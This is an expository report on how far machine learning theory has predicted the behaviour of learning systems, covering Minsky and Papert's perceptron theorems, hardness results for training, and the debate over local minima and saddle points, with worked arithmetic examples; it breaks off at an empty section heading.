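# How well machine learning theory has predicted what learning systems do

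## Learning from examples, and what counts as a prediction about it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Its dominant method today is deep learning, which uses neural networks, large formulas with many adjustable numbers. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2024) list some of deep learning's results, including the program that beat a top Go player in 2016, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and language models such as GPT-3.

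Machine learning theory is the mathematics of such systems. Theorists prove theorems about what a given kind of learner can represent, whether its training will succeed, and how well it will perform on new cases. For more than half a century, people have also used these theorems to predict what real systems would or would not be able to do. Some predictions held up well and others failed outright. Theory still has only modest standing among engineers. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about the field but concede that people train networks with methods discovered largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice.

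### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is built from units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. One popular choice, the ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Without the nonlinear function, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

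A small network might have one input x, two ReLU units and one output. The first unit computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, x − 1), and the output adds the two together, so both output weights are 1. For x = 2, the units give 2 and 1, and the output is 3. This network has seven adjustable numbers, called parameters or, loosely, weights: a weight and a bias for each unit, the two output weights and the output's own bias.

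Suppose the network is learning to square numbers from two training examples, 1 → 1 and 2 → 4. It outputs 1 and 3, so it is right on the first and 1 too low on the second. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Here it can be the average squared error, (0² + 1²)/2 = 0.5. Training changes the parameters to make the loss small. The standard method is gradient descent, which calculates how steeply the loss rises or falls as each parameter increases slightly, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

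To keep the arithmetic short, training here changes only the two output weights. The slope of the loss is −2 for the first and −1 for the second, so raising either one lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, they move from 1 and 1 to 1.2 and 1.1. The answers become 1.2 and 3.5. The first answer is slightly worse than before, but the loss still drops to 0.145. After a few hundred such steps, the output weights are very close to 1 and 2, where both answers are exactly right and the loss is zero.

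Real training differs mostly in scale. It adjusts all the parameters and usually computes each step from a small random batch of examples, which is why it is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the step size (the learning rate) or the width.

The network gets its two training examples right, but it was meant to learn squaring. At x = 1.5 it outputs 2.5 instead of 2.25, and at x = 3 it outputs 7 instead of 9. Practitioners therefore keep some examples from the same source out of training and test the network on them. When the answers are labels, such as "cat" or "dog", they count mistakes. A network that mislabels 2 in every 100 training pictures and 9 in every 100 new ones has a training error of 2 percent and a test error of 9 percent. The difference, 7 percentage points, is its generalization gap. Generalization means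 low test error after training. Overfitting means fitting the training examples in a way that raises test error.

### Three questions

Theorists have mostly split the subject into three topics. Petersen and Zech arrange their book by approximation, optimization and statistical learning, and *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) lists the same three as expressiveness, optimization and generalization. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), Zhao also starts with these three but argues that newer topics, such as scaling laws and interpretability, do not reduce to them.

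The two-unit network cannot represent squaring, because its graph has at most three straight pieces whatever its parameters, and a parabola is curved. Adding units allows more pieces and a closer fit. The universal approximation theorem extends this to any continuous function on a closed, bounded range of inputs, which some network with a single layer of hidden units can approximate as closely as one likes. The theorem does not establish how many units that takes or whether anyone could find their weights.

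In the example, if training adjusts only the output weights, the loss is convex (shaped like a bowl), and gradient descent with small enough steps provably reaches the bottom. Once training also adjusts the hidden units, the loss is no longer convex and may have local minima, which are settings that no small change improves, though a better setting exists elsewhere. Practical networks are trained this way, so, as Petersen and Zech point out, there is in general no guarantee that training ends at the best setting.

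A network can fit its training data perfectly and still fail to generalize. For example, the seven parameters could instead be set so that the first unit computes max(0, 3x − 2), with an output weight of 1, and the second computes max(0, x − 2). The network then fits both training examples perfectly, and the second unit's output weight has no effect on the training loss because that unit gives zero on both. For x = 3, the network gives the correct answer, 9, if that weight is 2, but it answers 107 if the weight is 100.

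Theorists call a network overparameterized when it has enough parameters to fit its training set perfectly, which usually means more parameters than examples. The performance of such a network on new data depends heavily on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. The bias may come from the architecture, the starting weights or the training procedure. In *Puzzles of modern machine learning*, Barak (2019) concludes that low training loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new data, so a theorist cannot explain how training reaches a low loss and then treat generalization as a separate problem.

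### From theorem to forecast

Petersen and Zech remark that most of these questions have reassuring answers under certain assumptions, and that the assumptions often do not apply to deep learning in practice. A list of theorems is therefore a poor guide to how well theory has predicted anything. Scoring the predictions means keeping four things apart in each case:

1. the theorem, meaning exactly what someone proved;
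2. its assumptions about the network, the data and the training method;
3. the forecast that people drew from it, which may be the theorist's own or somebody else's, and may go well past the theorem;
4. what happened when people built the system and measured it.

Zhao's book similarly lists, for each theory, the mathematical object it controls, the assumptions it rests on and the phenomena it leaves out.

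The simplex method, an old example from outside machine learning, shows how much the four can differ. Dantzig proposed it in the 1940s for linear programming, the problem of optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. In 1972 Klee and Minty proved that, with any of its common rules for choosing the next move, the method takes time exponential in the number of variables on some linear programs. The theorem is correct, but it concerns the hardest inputs, which Klee and Minty constructed for the proof. In practice the method routinely solves programs with millions of variables, as Roughgarden (2020) recounts in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*. Anyone who took the theorem at face value would have wrongly predicted that the method would be too slow on large problems.

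Guarantees can mislead in the cheerful direction as well. The ellipsoid method was the first to come with a proof of polynomial running time on every linear program, and in practice it cannot compete with simplex. (Interior-point methods, which arrived five years after it, have both the proof and the speed.)

By 1972, people had been using the simplex method for over twenty years, so they didn't need a theorem to judge how well it worked. A new technology has no such history, so a theorem may be the best evidence available. A wrong inference from the theorem does the most damage in that situation.

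The mistake in the simplex case is to assume that what holds for some inputs also holds for the inputs people actually have. Another mistake is to treat the lack of a guarantee as a guarantee of failure. Convexity is enough for gradient descent to succeed, but gradient descent may also succeed without it. Similarly, a guarantee that is too weak to be useful doesn't predict failure. A proof that test error will stay below 130 percent is valid for any classifier, since error can't exceed 100 percent. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, and it is no evidence that the classifier is bad.

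Sometimes the trouble is that the formal problem covers far more cases than the practical one. Clustering, the task of sorting points into coherent groups, is NP-hard (in effect, intractable in general) under almost every natural formal definition of the goal. Yet simple programs regularly find the groups that a person would pick out. Roughgarden suggests that clustering may be hard only when it doesn't matter, since there is no reason to cluster the difficult cases if they are just points with no clear groups.

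This report uses three terms for the cases a theorem covers. A worst-case result is about the hardest possible data, target or network. An average-case result is about typical behaviour under a stated probability distribution. A uniform assumption treats all functions, targets or goals as equally likely.

For example, one simple version of the QuickSort program always splits the list around its first item. It takes on the order of n² steps to sort a list of n items that is already in order, but on the order of n log n steps on average if every ordering is equally likely. Hoare proved the average result in 1962, and *Distributional Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2020) works through it. For a million items, that is roughly a trillion steps against twenty million. If every ordering is equally likely, a list of ten items has only one chance in 3,628,800 of arriving already sorted, but people often give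 programs sorted lists.

According to Roughgarden, worst-case analysis predicts performance well when it varies little between inputs of the same size. The analysis also helps people choose between algorithms and invent new ones, so a theorem can be useful even if it predicts poorly. Roughgarden rates worst-case analysis highly as a source of new algorithms. In deep learning, Simon and colleagues see theorists moving away from worst-case bounds and towards average-case predictions that an experiment could refute.

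### Predictions and later explanations

After a surprise, somebody usually comes up with a theory to explain it, which philosophers of science call accommodation. In older usage, they reserved "prediction" for a consequence that nobody had yet verified when the theory was built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Patrick Maher's thought experiment about the difference. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the apparently random results, and adds that toss 100 will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before any toss, and the first 99 come out as written. Both now hold the same theory, and the same 99 tosses agree with it, but most people would put more trust in the second person's prediction of heads. Guessing would get all 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so that person very probably has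 a method that works.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the weakness of accommodation to overfitting by the theorist. Data contain noise, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit the noise. They rely on a score that the statistician Akaike devised to estimate how accurately a model will predict. The score is the logarithm of the probability of the data under the model's best-fitting version, minus the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter therefore raises the score only if it raises that logarithm by more than one. A theorist who has not seen the data cannot have overfitted them. When both theories are available and anyone can compute their scores, Hitchcock and Sober see no further reason to care who predicted the data and who accommodated them.

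In deep learning the scores are rarely so easy to compute, and explanations are easy to find. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, showed this with a deliberately silly explanation. They rounded the parameters of some networks, counted the prime numbers among them, and found that the count tracked test performance through two effects that have puzzled researchers for years. The theory is useless even though the match is real. They argue that countless theories can describe an effect after the fact, and that a theory's fit to the data it was based on doesn't measure its worth.

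According to *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019), a related habit recurs in the field. Researchers form a hypothesis after seeing the results and present it as if it had come first. This need not be dishonest. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* attributes some of it to hindsight bias and discusses the usual remedy, which is to publicly register a time-stamped study plan before anyone collects or looks at the data. Forecasts drawn from theorems are seldom registered in this way. The nearest substitute is a dated source, such as a paper, textbook or talk, that shows the author made the forecast before the outcome was known.

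Some philosophers think it is a mistake to give so much weight to whether a theory came before its evidence. Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that a theory proposed in advance usually has independent grounds, and that those grounds are what support it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, gives a reason to favour the later explanation, which is that people are less likely to have manipulated data to suit a theory if the data came first. Dates can also mislead about whether a success is novel. Astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein's theory of relativity accounted for it, but the philosopher Elie Zahar still counted it as a novel success because Einstein had not used it to build the theory.

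These disputes are about whether a theory is true. A track record shows only whether someone who relied on the theory beforehand would have been right, and the dates matter for that even if Keynes is correct. An explanation that appears three years after a measurement may well be sound, but it could not have helped anyone who had to decide before the measurement. Its record as a forecast begins with the next result it correctly predicts.

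## Minsky and Papert's limits on perceptrons, 1969 to 1988

One of the best-known forecasts in the field came from theorems about the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. A perceptron answers a yes-or-no question about a picture, such as whether it shows a square. The picture is a pattern of black and white points on a grid called the retina. Each unit in the first layer, here called a detector, takes input from some of the points and outputs 1 or 0. An output unit answers yes if the weighted sum of the detectors' outputs exceeds a threshold. Training changes only the output unit's weights and threshold. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had 400 points and 512 detectors, each with input from at most 40 points (Olazaran, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, 1991).

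The trainer presents one example at a time and changes the weights only after a wrong answer. The trainer adds the detector outputs to the weights if the answer should have been yes and subtracts them if it should have been no. If some setting of the weights gets every example right, the perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that this procedure will find such a setting after finitely many corrections.

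A 1962 version by Novikoff, which appears in the University of Notre Dame's *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), also limits the number of corrections. Let x be the list of detector outputs for an example, with a constant 1 at the end so that the threshold becomes one more weight. Let y be +1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no. Suppose that some weights w\* of length 1 satisfy y(w\*·x) ≥ γ on every example, where γ is a positive number called the margin, and that no x is longer than R. Then the procedure makes at most R²/γ² corrections. The proof starts with all weights at zero. Each correction adds yx to the weights w, which raises w\*·w by at least γ, so after k corrections w is at least kγ long. A correction happens only when w gives the wrong answer, so it adds at most R² to the squared length of w. After k corrections, the squared length is therefore at most kR². Together,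 these limits give kγ ≤ R√k, so k ≤ R²/γ². For the question "are both of these two points black?", weights of 1 and 1 with a threshold of 1.5, rescaled to length 1, give a limit of 51 corrections.

The theorem doesn't help when no suitable weights exist. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) investigated which questions have no such weights. They also saw little value in the guarantee itself, because a machine with finitely many settings could find the right one by trying them all. A useful theorem would have to show that learning is much faster than that. They found geometric problems for which the learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina.

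### Exclusive-or, parity and connectedness

The smallest failure is exclusive-or, the task of deciding whether exactly one of two points is black. Suppose each detector takes input from a single point, with weights a and b and threshold t. When both points are white, the total is 0 and the answer should be no, so t is at least 0. A single black point should give yes, so a and b are each greater than t. Their sum is therefore greater than 2t, which is at least t. But a + b is the total when both points are black, and it must be at most t because the answer should be no. No choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four conditions.

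Adding another detector, which outputs 1 only when both points are black and has a weight of −2, solves the problem. With a = b = 1 and t = 0.5, the total is 1 when exactly one point is black and 0 otherwise, so every answer is correct.

Therefore, only perceptrons whose detectors each depend on a single point are unable to compute exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert measured a question's difficulty by its order, the smallest number k such that some perceptron answers the question correctly on every picture using detectors that each depend on at most k points. Exclusive-or has order 2. The question of whether a figure is convex has order at most 3, because a figure fails to be convex only if a white point lies on the line between two black ones, and a detector can check one such triple.

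Parity is whether the number of black points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that its order is the number of points in the retina, so at least one detector must depend on the whole picture. If each detector depends on at most k points, it is equivalent to a weighted sum of simpler detectors, each of which outputs 1 when all the points in some set of at most k are black. Parity doesn't change when points trade places, so if some weights work, their average over all rearrangements works too, and in that average all sets of the same size have the same weight. The total is then a polynomial of degree at most k in the number m of black points. On a retina of n points, this polynomial must be below the threshold at m = 0, above it at m = 1, and so on, crossing it n times. A polynomial of degree k can do that at most k times, so k is at least n.

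Connectedness is the property that the black points form a single piece. Its order grows without limit as the retina grows. To compute connectedness on a retina of 100 × 100 points whose opposite edges join up, a perceptron needs detectors that each depend on many hundreds of points.

Minsky and Papert proved a separate result for detectors that may depend on any number of points within a small circle. No perceptron built from such detectors can determine whether large figures are connected. The proof reaches the same contradiction as exclusive-or, using four long figures that differ only at their ends. The first is disconnected. Changing either end alone connects it, but changing both leaves it disconnected. The ends are too far apart for any detector to cover both, so the effects of the two changes on the total add up. Each change alone has to raise the total above the threshold, so both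 together raise it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected.

### The conjecture about more layers

These theorems require a correct answer on every possible picture, and they cover one trained layer on top of detectors with limited inputs. Parity is easy to compute without that limit. For n points, n detectors are enough if detector j outputs 1 when at least j points are black and 0 otherwise. With weights of 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, the weighted sum is 1 if the number of black points is odd and 0 if it is even. Each detector depends on the whole retina, as the theorem requires, but is only a simple threshold unit.

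Researchers in the 1960s hoped to train more than one layer of a network, but Minsky and Papert had little mathematics on this. They noted that a network can answer only questions of finite order if it has no loops and each unit takes a limited number of inputs. With two layers of detectors and ten inputs per unit, for instance, each second-layer detector depends on at most 100 points. Without the limit on inputs, they saw only "the monster of vacuous generality". Late in the book, they gave their "intuitive judgment that the extension" to many layers "is sterile". They called explaining or rejecting that judgment an important research problem, and acknowledged that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem for many-layered machines.

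The judgment was wrong, since modern deep learning is this extension. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls it the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. But the judgment doesn't follow from any of the theorems, and Minsky and Papert presented it as intuition. They were looking for a guarantee that training would work, and multilayer networks succeeded without one.

### Whether the book ended the research

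Popular histories often blame the book for the long slump in neural network research and funding that followed. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026), for example, credits it with triggering this first "AI winter". Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, complains that people read the book as proof that neural networks were finished, although it had shown much less than that, and more than half of it was favourable to perceptrons. He concedes that the book misleadingly suggested that one-layer perceptrons were central to the field. He also admits to some hostility, and to wanting to stop money and effort going into practical applications that he considered misguided.

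Neural network research was already declining before *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, so the book alone doesn't explain the decline. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University gave up on neural networks around 1965. Widrow told Olazaran that they had "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training several layers. Their learning rule for one layer worked well in adaptive antennas, so they moved to those. At the Stanford Research Institute, a second large project was running out of money by the mid-1960s. Its members turned to a mobile robot called Shakey and to symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programmers write explicit rules and representations. One of them, Nils Nilsson, had written in 1965 that no efficient rule existed for training all the layers of a machine.

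The limits of a single layer were also known before 1969. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate them. In 1962, Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen open problems. He named separating a figure from its background, a problem closely related to connectedness, as one of the two most baffling.

Minsky and Papert may still have contributed to the decline before 1969. Minsky had argued against perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s and in print in 1961. He was also an occasional consultant to the Stanford Research Institute, which hired one of his former students for the robot project. Olazaran concludes that the arguments against perceptrons had done considerable damage by the mid-1960s and that the book was a final push. Much of the evidence comes from interviews in 1989, long after the events, but Nilsson's 1965 statement supports what the participants remembered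 about training. They describe a practical failure to train several layers, which nobody had proved impossible.

Perceptron researchers answered the book. In 1970 David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, wrote that these researchers had regarded the one-layer machine as "a temporary handhold", while Minsky and Papert took it for the final structure. Block added that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, or which of the two patterns on the book's cover is connected. These replies changed little. Rosenblatt continued his research but died in a boating accident in 1971. In a later article, Olazaran argues that the official view of the debate, that researchers had to abandon neural networks, came from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funding and authority.

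### Backpropagation and the 1988 reply

A practical way to train several layers became widely known when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). Backpropagation calculates the slopes that gradient descent needs for every weight in a layered network. It runs the network forward on an example, measures the error at the output, then works backwards one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each unit and weight contributed to the error. The method needs units whose output changes smoothly, because a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope.

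In 1986, one of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's tests was to decide whether a row of six black or white points reads the same from either end. They cited *Perceptrons* for a proof that this task requires an intermediate layer. A network with two intermediate units learned it in 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows. Their method was not guaranteed to avoid local minima, but their networks very rarely got stuck in bad ones. Papert reports that another network from 1986 learned exclusive-or, which is parity on two points, after 2,232 presentations of single examples.

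The results count against the conjecture but contradict none of the theorems. Both tasks have order 2. For mirror symmetry, a detector for each pair of opposite points can check whether the two differ, so a perceptron with well-chosen detectors could have learned the task in the 1960s. The advance was that training now produced the detectors. The tests were also far from the cases that the theorems show to be hard, such as parity on a large retina, which gradient descent fails to learn even with several layers.

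Minsky and Papert replied in a new chapter for the 1988 edition of their book. By Papert's account, they suggested that the revival might lack a sound basis, because all the experiments were on toy problems and no theory showed that the networks would still perform well at realistic sizes. Papert took their theorems as a warning that networks "scale very badly", and saw the slow learning of exclusive-or as a mild symptom of this. He remarked that researchers could easily have run the new demonstrations on the computers of 1970, which suggests that slow hardware had not held them up.

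Minsky and Papert's complaint about missing theory was fair, but their forecast about scale was wrong. Much larger networks, such as GPT-3 with its 175 billion parameters, have done far more than those of 1986.

### Connectedness and depth

In *Foreword*, written for a later reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) asks what Minsky and Papert understood that neural network researchers had missed. He considers whether the book killed perceptron research the wrong question. Connectedness is a good problem to examine for an answer, since deciding whether a figure is connected seems to require following a path step by step, and a network without loops has only as many steps as it has layers.

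Someone posting under Minsky's name on the web forum LessWrong later pointed out, correctly, that backpropagation refutes none of the theorems, because they concern whether suitable weights exist. The commenter also made the much stronger claim that even a multilayer network cannot judge connectedness unless it has about as many layers as the retina has points. The commenter argued that a network without loops can't carry out the necessary recursion, but admitted to having no decent proof of the claim.

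That claim is false, as a simple construction shows. The network has a unit for every pair of points, which outputs 1 if a path through black points joins them. The first layer finds paths of one step, between neighbouring black points. In each later round, the network joins two points if some third point already has a path to both, which doubles the length of path it can find. Each round takes two layers, one to check every possible third point and one to combine the results. On a retina of 100 × 100 points, fourteen rounds cover paths of up to 16,384 steps, longer than any possible path. With a few more layers to read the picture and give the answer, the network has about 30 layers, compared with the commenter's 10,000 or so. This crude version needs about a trillion units per round, but that number grows with the cube of the number of points, not exponentially.

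Minsky and Papert had found another clue in 1969, when they were surprised by how little memory an ordinary serial computer needs to judge connectedness. In 2005 the computer scientist Omer Reingold proved that memory proportional to the logarithm of the network's size is enough to judge whether any network of points and two-way links is connected. Any problem that a computer can solve with so little memory can also be solved by threshold circuits, which are networks of perceptron-like units. Their depth grows only logarithmically with the input's size, and their size grows no faster than a polynomial in it.

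Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved a similar result for the transformer, the type of neural network used in current language models. With suitable weights, a transformer with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers can decide whether a path joins two given points in any graph of n points. For 10,000 points that is 46 layers, and each doubling of n adds two more. The proof does not establish whether training would find such weights.

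The commenter was probably right that the number of layers has to grow with the retina. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformers to a model of computing in which many machines with limited memory work in rounds. Every known method for testing connectivity in that model appears to need a number of rounds that grows at least logarithmically with n, and computer scientists conjecture that no faster method exists. If they are right, two layers per doubling is within a constant factor of the best possible rate.

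## Local minima and the hardness of training, 1986 to 2018

For about two decades after backpropagation became widely known, many researchers still thought the lack of a training guarantee would matter because gradient descent would get trapped in poor local minima.

If a loss is convex, a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, and the slope is zero only where the loss is lowest. *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) uses a tiny network whose loss is not convex. The network multiplies its input x by two weights in turn, with no nonlinear function, so its output is w₁w₂x. It should output 1 when x is 1, and its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a loss of 0, but (0, 0), halfway between them, gives a loss of 1.

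The point (0, 0) is a saddle point, not a local minimum. The slope there is zero, but the loss falls if both weights rise together and rises if one goes up while the other goes down. Gradient descent would stay there only if it started exactly there or approached from exactly the wrong direction.

This loss is non-convex but has no bad local minima. An arbitrary non-convex function could have its lowest point in a narrow pit that cannot be detected from the slope anywhere else. Arora remarks in *Opening the black box* that no fruitful theory is possible for fully general non-convex functions. A guarantee has to rely on particular properties of the network, the data or the starting weights.

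### Two worst-case theorems

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest studied a network with n yes-or-no inputs, two hidden threshold units and one output threshold unit. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights classify every training example correctly. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no method can decide this in polynomial time for every training set.

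The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a training set. The puzzle is to divide some people between two rooms so that no committee has all its members in one room. The network has one input per person. The right answer is yes when all inputs are 0, no when exactly one person's input is 1, and yes when the 1s mark exactly the members of a committee. Six further examples, on three extra inputs, force the output unit to answer yes only when both hidden units do. For each person, at least one hidden unit must therefore answer no, and that unit determines the person's room. If one unit answered no to every member of a committee separately, each member's weight would be negative enough to bring the total below the threshold, and so would the sum of their weights. The unit would then answer no to the whole committee, where the right answer is yes. Suitable weights therefore exist exactly when the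 puzzle has a solution.

Blum and Rivest took the theorem as further evidence that training is "intrinsically difficult". They noted that people can usually solve only small cases of an NP-complete problem exactly. J. Stephen Judd had already shown that, for a more irregular class of networks, getting even two-thirds of the examples right is hard in the worst case.

Blum and Rivest's hardness theorem failed as a forecast about practice. Large networks now routinely fit large training sets perfectly, which Arora says went against experts' intuitions. The theorem covers a fixed network with two hidden units and the worst possible data, whereas engineers can choose a bigger network to fit the data they have. Blum and Rivest recognized that a larger model can make the same data easy to fit. Training is also NP-complete for a variant of their network whose output unit computes exclusive-or, but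 a perceptron that receives all products of pairs of inputs can classify any training set that the variant can. Linear programming finds that perceptron's weights in polynomial time.

The theorem also concerns units that jump from 0 to 1, which gradient descent can't train. Blum and Rivest expected it to extend to smooth units. In 1994 DasGupta and colleagues extended it to one kind of piecewise-linear unit, but pointed out that the problem is trivial for some smooth units. In 2021, after engineers had been training very large networks for years, *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, by Abrahamsen and colleagues, showed that finding weights with a total error below a given level is as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations and inequalities in real numbers. That problem is probably harder than anything in NP.

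The other theorem is about the number of local minima. In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (1995), Auer, Herbster and Warmuth studied a single unit with d inputs that uses the logistic function, a smooth step from 0 to 1. They constructed sets of n examples for which the unit's squared error has ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ separate local minima. That is 25 minima for ten examples with two inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ for a thousand examples with 100 inputs.

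In their construction each example has only one nonzero input, so the loss is a sum of d functions, each depending on one weight. The output stays between 0 and 1, so each example's squared error is bounded and flattens out far from its minimum. Examples of very different magnitudes can therefore each add a local minimum to the same function without erasing the others, which gives each function ⌊n/d⌋ local minima. Any choice of one minimum per weight is a local minimum of the full loss.

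Auer and colleagues also showed that the difficulty disappears under either of two conditions. If some weights fit every example perfectly, every local minimum of the single unit's loss is a global minimum. If the unit is trained with the entropic loss instead of squared error, the loss is convex whatever the data. The entropic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. They left open whether natural data ever produce exponentially many minima.

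### Early evidence that training was easy

People training networks reported something quite different. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, taught networks exclusive-or hundreds of times and got stuck twice. Both times, a network with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output reached the same local minimum, where it answered two of the four patterns correctly and gave 0.5 for the others. In many hundreds of runs on various problems, they found only one other situation with this kind of local minimum. Their student Yves Chauvin found that networks with more hidden units learned faster. Exclusive-or took about 245 presentations with two hidden units and about 120 with 32.

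In their 1986 paper, Rumelhart and colleagues added that they had found poor minima only in networks with just enough connections for the task. They suggested that a few more connections would add dimensions to the weight space, which would provide paths around the barriers. This conjecture, based on small experiments, has held up better than the forecasts people drew from the hardness theorems.

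Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, noted that no analytical result yet supported such optimism, and proved one for linear networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error. Under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum is a global one, and every other point of zero slope is a saddle. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved the same for linear networks of any depth, and showed that those with more than one hidden layer have saddles with no downward curvature in any direction. For example, with three weights in a row, the loss near zero is about 1 − 2w₁w₂w₃, so its slope and curvature are both zero when all the weights are zero.

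A linear network can compute only a weighted sum of its inputs, so these theorems don't cover the networks people use. But they show that a non-convex loss with many saddle points can still have no local minima worse than the global minimum.

### The turn to convex methods

According to a review in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), machine learning researchers had largely abandoned neural networks by the late 1990s, and they commonly thought that gradient descent would get trapped in poor local minima. Many turned to methods such as the support vector machine, whose training problem is convex.

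LeCun blamed theory more bluntly in 2017, after Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in a prize lecture at the field's main conference. In a reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun wrote that the attitude Rahimi showed had led researchers to abandon neural networks "for over 10 years", although the networks worked well in many situations. LeCun said researchers had preferred "provable" convex methods because neural networks lacked convergence guarantees, and compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light.

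LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had kept working on neural networks through those years, so this account comes from the side that won. It also leaves out that deep networks often did train badly. In 2007 LeCun and Bengio wrote, in a passage quoted on a Simon Fraser University course page, that gradient descent from random starting weights appeared often to get "trapped in poor local minima or plateaus". Local minima were mostly the wrong diagnosis, but the lack of a convergence theorem made it easy to believe. The main obstacle was that gradients shrank as they passed back through many layers, and better starting weights and units largely removed it.

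### Saddle points and a hundred coin tosses

By 2014 researchers knew that large networks trained well and wanted to know why. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) argued that intuitions from two or three dimensions mislead people about loss functions with thousands of weights.

At a point of zero slope, the loss may curve up or down in each direction, and the point is a local minimum only if the loss curves up in all of them. As a toy model, suppose there are 100 directions and the loss curves up in each with probability one half, independently of the rest. The chance that it curves up in all 100 is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, so almost every point of zero slope in this model is a saddle, where the loss curves down in at least one direction.

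The independence assumption is doubtful, since every weight acts on the same examples and the layers multiply one another's effects. It fails even for large random matrices, the standard model of these curvatures, where the chance that all 100 are positive is far smaller than 1 in 10³⁰. The assumption that each direction curves upward with probability one-half is also doubtful, because at a setting that fits every example perfectly, the loss is already zero and no direction can lead down. If the probability were 0.9, the chance for all 100 would be about 1 in 38,000. Gradient descent also moves downhill rather than picking points of zero slope at random, so it could still often end at a rare minimum with a wide basin.

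Dauphin and colleagues relied on a more careful result by the physicists Alan Bray and David Dean, who had studied functions drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions. They found that the higher the function is at a point of zero slope, the larger the fraction of directions that curve downward. In such functions, local minima far above the lowest value are exponentially rare.

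Bray and Dean's result applies to random Gaussian functions, so Dauphin and colleagues tested whether it also describes the loss of real networks. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on shrunken versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They found points of zero slope using Newton's method, which can converge to saddles as well as minima. The points lay along a curve, with more downward directions at higher loss, as Bray and Dean's result predicts. The curvatures didn't follow the exact distribution in the theory, and many were close to zero, which indicates plateaus.

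The test supports the claim that poor minima are rare, at least in small networks. Dauphin and colleagues also thought saddle points could slow training dramatically, and they designed a method to escape them. The evidence for this second claim is weaker. Goodfellow and colleagues looked for signs that saddle points or local minima had slowed SGD in their own networks and found none. Engineers mostly kept using variants of plain gradient descent.

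Anna Choromanska and colleagues, including LeCun, offered a theory for larger networks in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2015). They showed that, under certain assumptions, the loss of a ReLU network has the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a physics model of a disordered magnet. In that model, most local minima lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum, and minima outside the band become exponentially rarer as the system grows. They also trained many networks with 25 to 500 hidden units on shrunken MNIST images and found that the larger networks' final losses varied less from run to run.

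The experiment agrees with the theory, but the theory's assumptions are false. It assumes that the input doesn't affect whether a path through the network is active, but in a real ReLU network the input and the weights determine which units are active. It also assumes that the inputs to different paths are independent, although thousands of paths start from the same pixel. Choromanska and colleagues acknowledged the problem and in 2015 posed an open question, whether these assumptions could be removed, which Kawaguchi's theorem partly answers.

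### Straight lines and curved paths

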